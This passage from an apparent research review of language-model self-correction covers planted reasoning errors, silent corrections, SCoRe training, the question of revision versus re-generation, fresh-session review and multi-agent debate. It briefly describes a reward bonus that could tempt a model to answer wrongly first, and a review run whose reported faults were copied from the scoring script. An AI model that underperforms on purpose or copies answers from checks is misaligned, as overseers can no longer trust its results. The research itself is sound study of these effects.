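In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) planted text in models' reasoning and found that the models' checks were similarly narrow. They tested five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, all trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, on problems in mathematics, science and coding. The planted text was either empty rambling, a solution to an unrelated question, a solution to a slightly altered version of the original question, or reasoning that led to a wrong answer to the original question.

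When asked whether a thought was unhelpful, most models easily recognized rambling and unrelated thoughts. They were much worse at recognizing incorrect ones, and even found this harder than solving the questions from scratch. When the same thoughts were inserted at the start of the models' reasoning and the models continued from there, accuracy dropped for every type of thought, by as much as 92% of its original value. Models that could recognize a bad line of reasoning when asked did not necessarily abandon it.

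The researchers gave the largest model the first tenth of an unrelated thought, then read 30 of its successes and 30 of its failures. In 16 of the successes, the model stopped and noticed that it was working on the wrong question. In nine others, it returned to the right question only in its final response, and in the remaining five it guessed correctly. In 29 of the failures, the model also paused at least once to re-examine its work, but it only checked steps within the unrelated problem.

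These failures look more like continuation than rationalization, because the model carried on with a line of thought instead of defending a conclusion. They also show that "Wait, let me check" is poor evidence of a real test, because a model can check every calculation without comparing its work with the question.

Adding an instruction to find and correct mistakes hardly helped. Ending the planted thought with "But wait, let me think again" raised accuracy by 0.15 to 0.34 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for incorrect thoughts and for complete solutions to an altered question. Even then, accuracy with these two types of planted thought was at most about half of what the models achieved without one. Larger models were worse than smaller ones at recovering from short unrelated thoughts.

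### Corrections that leave no trace

Models can also correct errors without writing that they have done so. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted arithmetic slips in the reasoning of four models, three of them trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. In one example, "3 + 4 = 6" led the reasoning to $20, but the model's final answer was the correct $18. On altered GSM8K problems, the three R1 models gave a right final answer after wrong reasoning in 55% to 78% of cases, and corrected the slip openly in fewer than 6%. The fourth model, Qwen3-4B, corrected the slip openly more often, in 42.7% of these problems and 81.9% of a harder set.

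This exposes a weakness in the substitution test. When the researchers altered the reasons and the answer stayed right, that didn't prove the reasoning had no effect on the answer, because the model may have corrected the error without saying so. Likewise, how bland or detailed a critique is doesn't prove whether the model checked its answer.

The model might instead have remembered the answer or solved the problem again after its reasoning ended. Phan and colleagues still found the effect on new problems that were not public, which makes memory a less likely explanation. The effect also persisted when they hid the question and when they made the final answer begin with a reference to the reasoning above. These two checks are weaker evidence against the model solving the problem again, because the reasoning may repeat enough of the question for it to do so.

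The models recovered from natural errors less often than from planted ones. In the model with the highest rate, 1.9% of all answers on the unaltered problems were right after wrong reasoning. Its reasoning went wrong in 17.5% of cases, so it silently recovered from about 11% of its errors. The other models recovered from smaller shares. A planted slip in simple addition is probably easier to catch than a mistake the model makes because it misunderstands the problem.

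Phan and colleagues then looked for this ability in the models' activations. Across 1,000 questions, they subtracted the average activations in normal runs from those in runs that had recovered from a planted error. They call the resulting direction the critique vector. The words most closely associated with it include "wrongly", "Nope" and "Wait". Adding the vector while Qwen3-4B worked on altered GSM8K problems raised its accuracy from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just above 50%.

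The intervention shows that this direction affects error correction, so the models do more than write convincing reviews. Adding the vector had much less effect on ordinary problems. It raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on unaltered GSM8K from 57.7% to 62.9% but lowered its MATH-500 accuracy slightly, from 93.0% to 92.8%. The 57.7% is hard to interpret because the same model scored 96.0% on GSM8K elsewhere in the study, where the conditions must have been different. Adding the vector also made some models more likely to reject correct reasoning.

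### How training can teach a model to leave its answer alone

A review may change nothing because training rewarded the model for getting its first answer right and never for repairing a wrong one. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this problem and proposed a remedy using reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In their set-up, the model answered a problem, was told to correct any error, and answered again without writing a separate critique.

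Suppose training rewards the model's second answer with 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model can earn the reward by repairing a wrong first answer, or by giving its best answer immediately and repeating it. Both strategies may score equally well on the training problems, but only repairing helps when the first answer to a new problem is wrong. Kumar and colleagues found that this kind of training improved both answers without widening the gap between them. The model soon learned to keep its first answer most of the time, which they call behaviour collapse.

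Training by imitation can have the same result. The researchers trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on examples that paired wrong solutions with right ones, along with examples in which both solutions were right. On mathematics problems, the model then scored 55.0% on both attempts, and no answer changed from wrong to right or right to wrong.

Their remedy, SCoRe, has two stages. The first rewards a right second answer but penalizes the model for changing how it writes first answers, so it continues to make mistakes that it can practise correcting. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus,

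bonus = α × (r2 − r1),

where r1 and r2 are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive constant. With α = 2, the totals are as follows, leaving out the penalties that keep the model close to its original behaviour.

| First answer | Second answer | r1 + r2 | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −2 | −1 |
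| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bonus rewards a model for correcting a wrong answer and penalizes it for spoiling a right one. But whenever α is greater than 1, as the researchers recommend, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns more reward than two right answers, so a model could in principle learn to get its first answer wrong. This does not seem to have happened on the mathematics problems, where 60.0% of first answers were right with or without the bonus.

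Before SCoRe training, Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4% when it revised its answers. After training, it rose from 60.0% to 64.4%. Most of this 15.6-point improvement in the effect of revision came from leaving right answers alone. The share of problems on which the model changed a right answer to a wrong one fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, while the share on which it fixed a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%.

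On programming problems, where the model was Gemini 1.0 Pro, more of the improvement came from repairs. The share of problems where revision fixed a wrong answer rose from 7.9% to 15.2%, and the share where it spoiled a right one fell from 4.9% to 3.0%. Training can evidently teach a model to repair its answers, but a better score after revision isn't enough to show that the model has learned to do this.

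*First Try Matters* found the same imbalance in ordinary reasoning models. Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of one model's first answers by 7.7 points, but the accuracy gained from its reflections rose by only 0.1 points. For a larger model, the figures were 4.6 and 0.3.

The researchers also trained two models on reasoning that corrected a wrong answer, reasoning that only confirmed right ones, or a mixture. They measured how often a wrong candidate answer was followed by a right one. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate was 5.3% when every example contained a correction and 5.0% when none did. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rates were 3.6% and 4.1%. Tsui, by contrast, attributed much of the benefit of his training traces to the corrections in them. The two results may be compatible, because Tsui planted his errors and even the confirming examples in this study could teach a model to check its work.

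### Rewarding the review itself

Several later methods reward the review as well as the answer. *OPERA* (2026) divides a model's reasoning into steps and gives credit for a reflection if it contains a listed reflection word and makes a reference answer more probable. The size of the increase doesn't matter. The reward also levels off as these steps accumulate, through the formula

reward = tanh(total credit / τ),

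where τ is a constant. If each successful step adds 1 and τ is 2, one step earns 0.46, two earn 0.76 and three earn 0.91, so long strings of reflections bring little extra reward.

This discourages reflections that defend a wrong answer when those reflections make the reference answer less probable. It doesn't fully separate testing from justifying, though, because once the model has the right answer, a sentence that only praises it could make the reference answer more probable and earn credit.

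*R2-Write* (2026), a method for training models to write, uses a separate model to extract the passages where the writer names a problem and proposes a solution, then scores those passages. This could encourage a model to invent problems in good drafts. To limit this, the method gives credit for reflection only if the final text also earns a positive score. *ReflexiCoder* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model that repeatedly reviews and rewrites code in a fixed format.

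Some evidence suggests that reflection can improve during training. In *R³L* (2026), models attempted a task, reflected on the attempt and tried again. Most set-ups initially gained almost nothing from the second attempt, but after a warm-up period all showed lasting gains. The measure compares the average reward of the two attempts, so it doesn't show whether the model repaired an error or succeeded by starting afresh. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* examines that distinction directly.

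Petrova and Vejsiu conclude from earlier studies that reinforcement learning, not imitation, makes self-correction usable. But reinforcement learning may need some existing ability to build on. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) trained models with weak Korean reasoning and then gave them wrong Korean solutions to correct. Reinforcement learning alone did not produce self-correction. In *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025), SCoRe-style training failed in a small model, with its reward falling towards zero. Training did not fail this way in a version that had first learned from examples, which supports the researchers' view that the original model was too poor at correcting itself for the method to work.

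## The rival explanation that revision is a second guess

The explanations so far for why a wrong answer survives review are that the model overlooks, excuses or defends it. A rival explanation is that the model simply answers the question again, with the draft as one more piece of text in the prompt. This is re-generation, meaning revision that behaves like a fresh attempt rather than the repair of an error the model has found.

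Suppose a model has an 80% chance of getting each of 100 equally hard questions right, and its second answer ignores its first. On average, it loses 16 of its 80 right answers and fixes 16 of its 20 wrong ones, so accuracy stays at 80%. If the questions differ in difficulty, fewer answers change, but gains and losses still cancel out. A model that defended every first answer and changed nothing would also average 80%. We therefore can't use average accuracy to distinguish a model that guesses again from one that never changes its answers.

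### Right answers lost without outside help

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had four models answer questions, then review their answers and answer again for up to two rounds without external feedback. Accuracy generally fell.

| Model and test | First answer | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school arithmetic | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
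| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school arithmetic | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Llama-2, school arithmetic | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

On the arithmetic problems, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time. When it did change an answer, it more often went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Huang and colleagues explain that the model's first answer to a good prompt should already be its best, and that asking it to review that answer doesn't help it answer the question and may bias it towards an answer that fits the request.

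The second half of that explanation must account for most of the drop, because a plain second guess would not lower accuracy. GPT-3.5's fall from 75.8% to 38.1% on common sense must have come from something in the review. One of the review prompts was "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer," which implies that there are problems. The wording mattered a lot for Llama-2, which scored 58.0% on arithmetic after one round when the prompt asked it to verify whether its answer was correct, compared with the 43.5% in the table.

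Some earlier studies that reported gains from self-correction had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Random guessing would have raised it almost as much. Each question has five options, so replacing wrong answers with untried options at random would fix a quarter of them in the first round and the same number in the second, bringing accuracy to 75.8 + 24.2 / 2 = 87.9%.

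If revision is only another guess, the computation may be better used on independent guesses and a vote. With nine responses per arithmetic problem, voting reached 88.2% accuracy and a debate between copies of the model reached 83.0%. Guesses that share text are less independent. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) found that a small reasoning model's votes were more accurate when the answers branched off early in the text than late.

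### A comparison with people

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* is the fullest statement of the rival view. The researchers had people and models answer questions, then gave them an earlier answer to keep or revise. That answer could be the reviser's own or come from another person or model, and the design included people revising models' answers and vice versa. The people were non-expert crowdworkers, about five per item.

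There were three tasks. In the first, participants read 908 film reviews and guessed each reviewer's rating from 1 to 10. The second had 709 mathematics questions, each with four explanations and an answer that might be wrong. Participants had to pick the explanation that best matched the answer. The third had 250 questions about the order and timing of events.

The researchers scored the film ratings by mean squared error and the other tasks by accuracy. Mean squared error averages the squares of the errors, so a rating that is off by 2 counts as 4. Reflection gain is the percentage change from the first score to the second, and it is positive when the second score is better.

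| Reviser | Film-rating error, first and second | Gain, film ratings | Gain, mathematics | Gain, time questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large | 1.764, 1.855 | −5.1% | −1.0% | +1.8% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 2.011, 2.242 | −11.5% | 0.0% | −1.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.594, 2.058 | −29.2% | −1.7% | +2.2% |
| GPT-4o | 1.760, 2.021 | −14.8% | −1.8% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.786, 1.937 | −8.4% | +0.6% | −3.0% |
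| People, average | 2.431, 1.997 | +17.8% | +6.0% | +4.7% |

People improved on every task, which no model did. But they had more room to improve on film ratings, where their first attempts were worse than any model's and their revised ones were still worse than the first attempts of four of the five models. The researchers report even larger gains for majority votes among people, such as a rise from 90.3% to 97.6% on mathematics. Some of that gain may come from counting more votes, since the average number of answers per question rose from 4.4 in the first pass to 9.3 in the second.

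Two newer models did no better on the mathematics task. Over five runs, GPT-5-mini went from 96.8% to 96.4% and GPT-5.2 from 84.2% to 83.1%. GPT-5-mini's drop is smaller than the variation between runs. The researchers also tried up to five rounds of revision with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Almost all the change in accuracy came in the first round, and gains were close to zero after that.

The results for revising other people's and other models' answers fit the second-guess explanation. Models tended to make each other's film ratings worse but mostly improved people's ratings, which were less accurate to begin with. Whatever the source, the revision seemed to move towards the answer the reviser would have given anyway. Human revisers rarely made the answers from any source worse overall.

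### Evidence that fits more than one explanation

Models revised their wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as their right ones on mathematics, but only 0.9 to 1.6 times as often on film ratings. The researchers take the high ratios as a sign that models can detect their errors in mathematics but can't use this to improve their answers.

A second guess with no error detection would also produce a high ratio. In the example at the start of this section, the model changes 20% of its right answers and at least 80% of its wrong ones, which is a ratio of at least 4. To show that models detect errors, the researchers would need to compare their ratios with the ratios they get from pairs of fresh answers to the same question.

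The study included a fresh-answer control for accuracy, in which each model did the tasks ten more times without seeing its first answers and ten times while seeing them. On mathematics, seeing the first answers made no significant difference for four models and lowered Claude's accuracy from 82.9% to 80.9%. On the time questions, it again made no significant difference for four models, but it raised Claude's accuracy from 53.0% to 54.8%. This increase is statistically significant in the published results, although the accompanying text says there were no significant increases.

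The researchers conclude that revision on these two tasks is indistinguishable from answering again from scratch. They have shown this only for average accuracy, and a model that never changed its draft would have passed the same test. Measuring how often the answer changes when the model can see its draft and when it can't would distinguish the two cases.

They offer some evidence from the explanations' wording. In all five models, embeddings placed the second explanation closer than the first to the mean of several fresh explanations, which they read as a drift towards what the model usually writes. But if the second explanation were just another fresh one, it should on average be no closer to that mean than the first. The difference must arise either because the draft affects the second explanation or because the two prompts lead to different styles of explanation.

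The second-guess explanation fails the researchers' own test on film ratings, because all five models did significantly worse when revising than when answering afresh. The prompt had asked them to agree or disagree with the earlier rating, which may encourage changes for their own sake. When the researchers told the models to revise only if they found a specific error, the models changed far fewer ratings and the harm shrank but did not disappear.

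### Telling the model whether it is right

To separate finding errors from fixing them, the researchers told each model whether its answer to a mathematics question was right or wrong, without revealing the correct option. This is at most one bit of information per question. For Mistral-Large, 75.0% of first answers were right. It kept 97.8% of those and fixed 17.1% of the wrong ones, so by the formula from the first section,

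new accuracy = 0.750 × 0.978 + 0.250 × 0.171 ≈ 0.734 + 0.043 ≈ 0.776.

A model that knows its choice among four options is wrong would be right 33.3% of the time if it picked one of the other three at random. Mistral-Large was right only half as often. If random guesses had replaced its revisions of wrong answers, its accuracy would have been about 81.7%.

| Model | First answers right | Gain over ordinary revision | Wrong answers fixed |
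|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large | 75.0% | 3.5 points | 17.1% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 77.6% | 5.9 points | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o | 80.1% | 7.4 points | 33.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.9% | 6.5 points | 37.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 1.1 points | 41.3% |

A model can do worse than chance by keeping an answer after being told it is wrong, or by switching to another wrong option that looks plausible. The recovery rates don't show how often each happened. DeepSeek-R1's recovery rate of 41.3% is weak evidence that it did better than the 33.3% expected by chance, because it made only about 37 errors on the 709 questions, so the difference is about three questions.

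The stronger models fixed more of their errors here, but Li found the opposite on arithmetic when models had no such signal. GPT-3.5 and Claude corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger DeepSeek model. Li suggests that strong models make "deeper" errors. A second guess would explain this without any skill in reviewing, because a fresh attempt usually avoids a careless slip but repeats a misconception.

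### Can a review add information?

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* also gives a theoretical reason why self-review should fail. It defines the gain from a revision as the mutual information between the revised answer and the correct one, given the question and the previous answer. Mutual information measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another, on average. It can't be negative, because an ideal reasoner can ignore what it learns, so the "negative information gain" the paper reports must be a different quantity.

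What they calculated for the mathematics task is

gain = log₂(p₂) − log₂(p₁),

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of ten runs that gave the correct answer before and after revision. If the share falls from 0.8 to 0.7, the gain is log₂(0.7 / 0.8) ≈ −0.19 bits. This is a change in cross-entropy, which here measures how improbable the model makes the correct answer. For film ratings they used half the logarithm of the first error divided by the second, which for Claude's figures in the table is ½ log₂(1.594 / 2.058) ≈ −0.18 bits. The researchers acknowledge that these numbers restate accuracy and error on a common scale and are not separate evidence.

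Their main theoretical claim is that without external information, a model can't reduce its uncertainty about the correct answer by reading its own output. This is true of an ideal reasoner, but in mathematics an ideal reasoner has no uncertainty to reduce, because the question already determines the answer. Writing down 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68 adds no information about the product 17 × 24, but it makes a limited reasoner much more likely to reach 408. A review can help in the same way, by giving the model more computation.

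The human results raise the same difficulty. People who revised their own answers got no outside information either, so if they improved, the claim can't hold for every reasoner. (People who revised someone else's answer did get something new.)

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* provides a counterexample from models. It includes satisfiability problems, in which the model receives a list of conditions, such as "A is true or B is false", and must choose true or false for each letter so that all of them hold. A solution is hard to find but easy to check. The models revised their answers once without outside feedback. The last column is a calculation, explained below.

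| Model | First answer | After revision | At least one of two independent attempts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% | 65.0% | 57.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 82.9% | 84.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 94.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% | 95.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 97.0% | 100% | 99.9% |

If a model has accuracy a and makes two independent attempts at each of a set of equally hard problems, the chance that at least one attempt at a problem is right is 1 − (1 − a)², the figure in the last column. A second guess alone would leave accuracy at a. To reach the higher figure, the model would also have to recognize the right answer whenever it had one. Three models came within three points of that figure and Gemini 3 Pro Preview matched it. Mistral Large exceeded it by almost eight points, so it must have done more than guess twice and choose. It may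 have repaired drafts that were nearly right, or reasoned for longer the second time. A baseline with the same amount of computation would help to separate these possibilities, but the study doesn't have one.

Revision looked much more like a second guess on very hard, expert-level multiple-choice questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 11% of these right at first, then kept only 23% of its right answers and fixed 12% of its wrong ones when it revised. On the satisfiability problems, it had kept all of its right answers. The 23% comes from few questions, but the contrast is large. On another benchmark, revision also helped more on sub-tasks whose answers two other models had judged easier to verify. Revision may therefore amount to re-generation only when a model has no practical way to check its answer.

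### How much the draft matters

A more direct test of re-generation is to replace the draft with an empty one. Ning, Li and Yu (2026), in *Revision or Re-Solving?*, did this with pairs of models, in which one wrote the draft and the other revised it. They compared four accuracies. The first model answered alone (x₁), the second revised that draft (x₂), the second answered without a draft (x₃), and the second revised a placeholder with the right format but no content (x₄). The total gain then splits into three parts:

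x₂ − x₁ = (x₃ − x₁) + (x₄ − x₃) + (x₂ − x₄).

The gain from revision can be split into the effects of solving the problem again, of being asked to revise something, and of the draft's content. In one pair, GPT-4o-mini scored 33.3% on graduate-level science questions, and Gemini Flash raised this to 87.4% by revising its answers. Gemini Flash scored higher without those answers, at 89.9% with no draft and 90.4% with the placeholder. Solving the questions again therefore accounts for 56.6 points of the gain, the request to revise for 0.5, and the draft's content for −3.0.

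On code, however, weak drafts made strong revisers significantly less accurate than the placeholder did, and in one pair the harm grew with problem difficulty. Ning and colleagues suggest that the reviser gets stuck with the structure of a bad program. Good drafts helped weak revisers on both kinds of task. If the revisers had simply answered again, the drafts would not have affected their accuracy.

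These models were revising each other's work. When a model revises its own draft, the first part of the sum should be close to zero, because a fresh attempt by the same model is on average as good as the draft. Any lasting gain or loss then has to come from the request or from the draft, so if revision were only re-generation, we should expect no change on average.

Critiques can also change the outcome. In *When Hindsight is Not 20/20*, by Li, Yang and Ettinger, GPT-3.5 wrote four independent answers to a question, criticized each one, and then read everything before giving a final answer. On a test that requires combining several facts, it scored 76.2% this way, compared with 80.8% when it read the same kind of answers without critiques. But the critiques helped on a test of truthfulness.

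The critiques also made the model less likely to go with the majority of its answers. This hurt when most of them were right and helped when most were wrong, especially on hard questions.

In *Illusions of reflection*, models had to invent trick questions, and just telling them to try again after a failure worked about as well as two of the three styles of written reflection. The models also repeated errors more often than chance, but this doesn't count against the second-guess explanation, because the chance rate was based on the pooled failures of all eight models. A model with a habitual fault would repeat it more often than that rate predicts, even if it never saw its first attempt.

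### "Your answer" or "another annotator's"

The evidence for re-generation seems to conflict with the earlier finding that models cling to answers they can see, perhaps because of how the prompts were worded. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* uses second-pass prompts that describe the earlier answer as "another annotator's" and ask the model to agree or disagree with it. The paper prints only one such prompt for each task and states that people and models received identical prompts. It doesn't say outright that models revising their own answers also saw this wording, but it gives no other version for that case.

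If so, the models were revising their own answers as if someone else had written them. The prompts would then have lacked the label that seems to make models keep their answers, since Kumaran and colleagues' choice-supportive bias disappeared when the prompt attributed the answer to another model. The two sets of results would be compatible if models tend to keep answers labelled as their own and change the same answers more readily when they are attributed to someone else. This is an inference from the printed prompts, and neither group of researchers tested it.

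The label can't be the whole explanation. Huang and colleagues told models to review "your previous answer", and the models still abandoned many correct answers. An instruction to find problems may outweigh any tendency to keep the answer.

Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, found no sign of such attachment even when a model had actually written the text. Four mid-tier models wrote drafts that broke a simple rule, such as a requirement to use only capital letters. The researchers then proposed edits that a program had confirmed would fix the fault. Models rejected 15.3% of these edits to their own drafts in the original conversation, while other models seeing the same drafts afresh rejected 20.4%. The difference is −5.1 points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7), so a modest bias towards their own work remains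 possible. The comparison also depends on how strict the other models were, and their rejection rates ranged from 8.8% to 43.6%.

In a smaller pilot, Guey and Bougault changed only the label saying who wrote the draft. Models accepted 44.3% of the edits to "a draft you wrote" and 43.5% of those to a draft by "another AI model". This counts against a general effect of the label, although the pilot had only 11 drafts. The edits are also easier to judge than an obscure latitude, because the model can see both the rule and the proposed fix. In a self-critique loop, the model has to come up with the fix itself.

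Repeating the two-pass experiment with both labels would test the inference directly. Each model would revise the same answers twice, once described as its own and once as another annotator's, and would also answer the questions again from scratch. If the label matters, the model should change the answers less often when they are described as its own. If revision is only a second guess, the answers should change about as often under either label as they do between two attempts from scratch.

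## What makes a model reconsider

If a model is lenient towards text that appears to be its own, the easiest remedy is to show it the same text in a new conversation, which adds no information. Other remedies add an opponent, a record that the model made before anyone complained, or the result of running the code. Most of these take more work, and none works against every cause.

### A fresh session

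A fresh session removes the label "your previous answer" and takes the draft out of the model's turn. It also removes the instructions and reasoning that led to the draft, but it does not correct a misconception in the model's weights.

In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 produce 30 pieces of work in Korean: ten Python functions, ten technical documents and ten presentation scripts. Each piece then received five planted errors, such as counting Saturdays as business days in a calendar function. The same model reviewed every piece three times under each of four conditions.

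| Condition | What the reviewer saw | Faults reported per piece | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The work | 4.5 | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| One review, same session | The whole conversation | 5.6 | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with the request | The work and the original prompt | 4.3 | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Second review, same session | The conversation and the first review | 5.5 | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

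Precision is the share of reported faults that matched a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors that the reviewer found. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and Song averaged it over the pieces.

Reviewing in a fresh session beat reviewing a second time in the same session (p = 0.004). Its lead of 1.5 points over a single review in the same session could easily be chance (p = 0.26). The first version of the paper claimed that lead as a finding. Song later discarded one of the three same-session runs, because 92% of the faults it reported appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results file, and then withdrew the claim. With that run included, the lead would be significant. These results support using a new session for a second review, but that review may be no better than a single review in the original session.

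A difference in language complicates even the clear result, because the model reviewed in Korean in the original session and in English in the fresh ones. The model may review better in English, but the scoring program matched keywords against Korean descriptions, which would lower the scores of English reviews.

The planted errors also make this a weak test of entrenchment. They were added to finished work, so the conversation probably contained no reasoning that supported them. A fresh session should help most when the model has already argued for its mistake, which this experiment did not test.

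A review session uses about 5,000 tokens, compared with more than 50,000 in a typical working session. But a fresh session can't supply missing facts. Song used the method on a draft of the paper itself, and the first fresh session found 15 errors, including figures in the abstract that did not match the tables. It reported no problems with the references. A later session focused on the references found wrong or invented author names in 7 of the 15 entries.

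### Two sides and a judge

Debate keeps the draft in view and has another copy of the model argue against it. Liang and colleagues proposed a debate procedure to counter degeneration of thought. Every participant first receives the question and the rules. The affirmative debater answers, then the negative debater reads that answer, disagrees with it as prompted, and gives its own. If the judge decides that the exchange contains the correct solution, the debate ends. Otherwise, the debaters respond again with the full history in view. After three rounds, the judge has to extract a final answer from what they have written.

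Translation quality was highest when the judge could stop each debate, and most debates ended after one round. When Liang and colleagues forced the debates to continue, quality was best after the first round but still lower than when the judge could stop them.

The rules also set how much the debaters should disagree, with four levels ranging from consensus on every point to disagreement on every point. By default, the debaters need not fully agree. Demanding the most disagreement did not give the best results.

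The next table shows whose answer the judge chose on 200 ambiguous sentences.

| Judge | Affirmative | Negative | Affirmative chosen | Negative chosen | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 87 | 104 | 9 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 67 | 124 | 9 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 52 | 136 | 12 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 120 | 77 | 3 |

When one model played every role, the negative side, which spoke second, won more often. Liang and colleagues take this as a sign that the second debater corrects the first, though a judge might also favour whoever spoke last.

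When GPT-4 debated GPT-3.5, the GPT-4 judge chose GPT-4's answer 256 times out of 400 and GPT-3.5's 129 times. The paper concludes that a judge prefers its own model. But GPT-4 was also the better translator in the paper's tests, so a fair judge would have chosen it more often too. Separating the two explanations would have required a GPT-3.5 judge on the same pairings, which should lean towards GPT-3.5 if judges favour their own model.

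Translation quality depended more on the debaters than on the judge. Human raters gave translations by GPT-3.5 debaters 3.47 out of 5 with a weak Vicuna judge and 3.69 with a GPT-3.5 judge. Vicuna debaters scored 3.25 with the GPT-3.5 judge. Adding debaters lowered the score from 3.69 with two to 3.58 with three and 3.49 with four. Liang and colleagues read about a tenth of these debates and found that the debaters lost track of one another's views as the text got longer.

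On the counter-intuitive puzzles, debate generated 2.46 times as much text as a single step-by-step answer. Debate produces an objection that the model would probably not have raised unprompted, but it doesn't remove errors that all the copies share.

### Debate compared with a vote

The extra text could instead be used for several independent answers and a vote. *Debate or Vote* (2025) argues that debate by itself does not change the agents' expected accuracy. In its analysis, accuracy during a debate is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value, given everything so far, equals its present value.

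Discussion improves a group's average accuracy only if right answers persuade better than wrong ones. Suppose three of five agents have the right answer, and in each round every agent adopts the answer of an agent picked at random. Each agent then has a 3/5 chance of being right in the next round, the same as the share that was right before. If this continues, the group eventually becomes unanimous, but it agrees on the right answer only 60% of the time. A majority vote before the discussion would always have given the right answer.

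The researchers tested this on a set of formal logic problems, with agents that read only some of the others' answers. They ran the next round five times, and the average accuracy was about equal to that of the round before. They also tracked average accuracy over five rounds of full debate among copies of the small model Qwen2.5-7B.

| Test | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 54.0% | 48.8% | 49.4% |
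| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 77.4% | 72.7% | 72.9% |
| Professional medicine | 80.2% | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Formal logic | 49.4% | 44.9% | 40.5% |
| Sentence completion (HellaSwag) | 79.0% | 78.8% | 78.7% |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 82.3% | 82.8% | 83.4% |
| Choosing the preferred reply (HH-RLHF) | 46.1% | 46.0% | 45.6% |

Accuracy hardly changed on four of the seven tests and fell by 4 to 9 points on the other three. These results support the claim that debate does not help this model, but they don't fit a martingale very well, which predicts that accuracy stays constant on average. The debaters may still be more confident by the end, since confidence rose from round to round in the debates described earlier.

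Voting also beat debate in Huang and colleagues' test on school arithmetic, described earlier. The exception is Liang and colleagues' puzzles, where debate did better because the obvious answer is wrong. A vote tends to settle on that answer, while an instruction to disagree pushes the model away from it.

### Different methods

The usual reply to this objection is that the copies in a debate are too alike, and that different models or ways of reasoning matter more than the number of speakers. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested the second claim in *Breaking Mental Set to Improve Reasoning through Diverse Multi-Agent Debate*. "Mental set" is the psychological term for approaching a new problem in the way that worked on earlier ones.

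The researchers gave three copies of a model different methods. One reasoned step by step, one first stated the general principle behind the problem, and one wrote a Python program to calculate the answer. Each copy then read the others' solutions and revised its own, and a vote decided the final answer. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that mostly need no calculation, the researchers left out the Python method.

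| Method | GPT-4o-mini, mathematics | Llama-3-70B, mathematics | GPT-4o-mini, GPQA | Llama-3-70B, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step-by-step answer | 67.3% | 41.4% | 37.7% | 39.5% |
| Vote among three such answers | 68.6% | 43.9% | 40.0% | 39.7% |
| Debate, all step by step | 70.6% | 45.6% | 40.4% | 38.6% |
| Debate, different methods | 71.1% | 45.7% | 41.9% | 41.1% |

With GPT-4o-mini, the mixed debate solved four more of the 700 mathematics problems than the step-by-step debate. With Llama, it solved one more, but a debate in which every copy wrote programs did better than both, at 46.4%. So mixing methods added very little, if anything, to the best single method. The advantage of mixing is that nobody has to know in advance which method is best. A GPT-4o-mini debate in which every copy started from general principles reached only 66.0%.

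Changing the debaters' characters instead of their methods lowered the score. Liu and colleagues also tested Liang and colleagues' set-up, which has an affirmative and a negative side, on the mathematics problems. GPT-4o-mini scored 62.4%, about five points lower than with a single answer, probably because its first answers were usually right on these problems but not on the puzzles.

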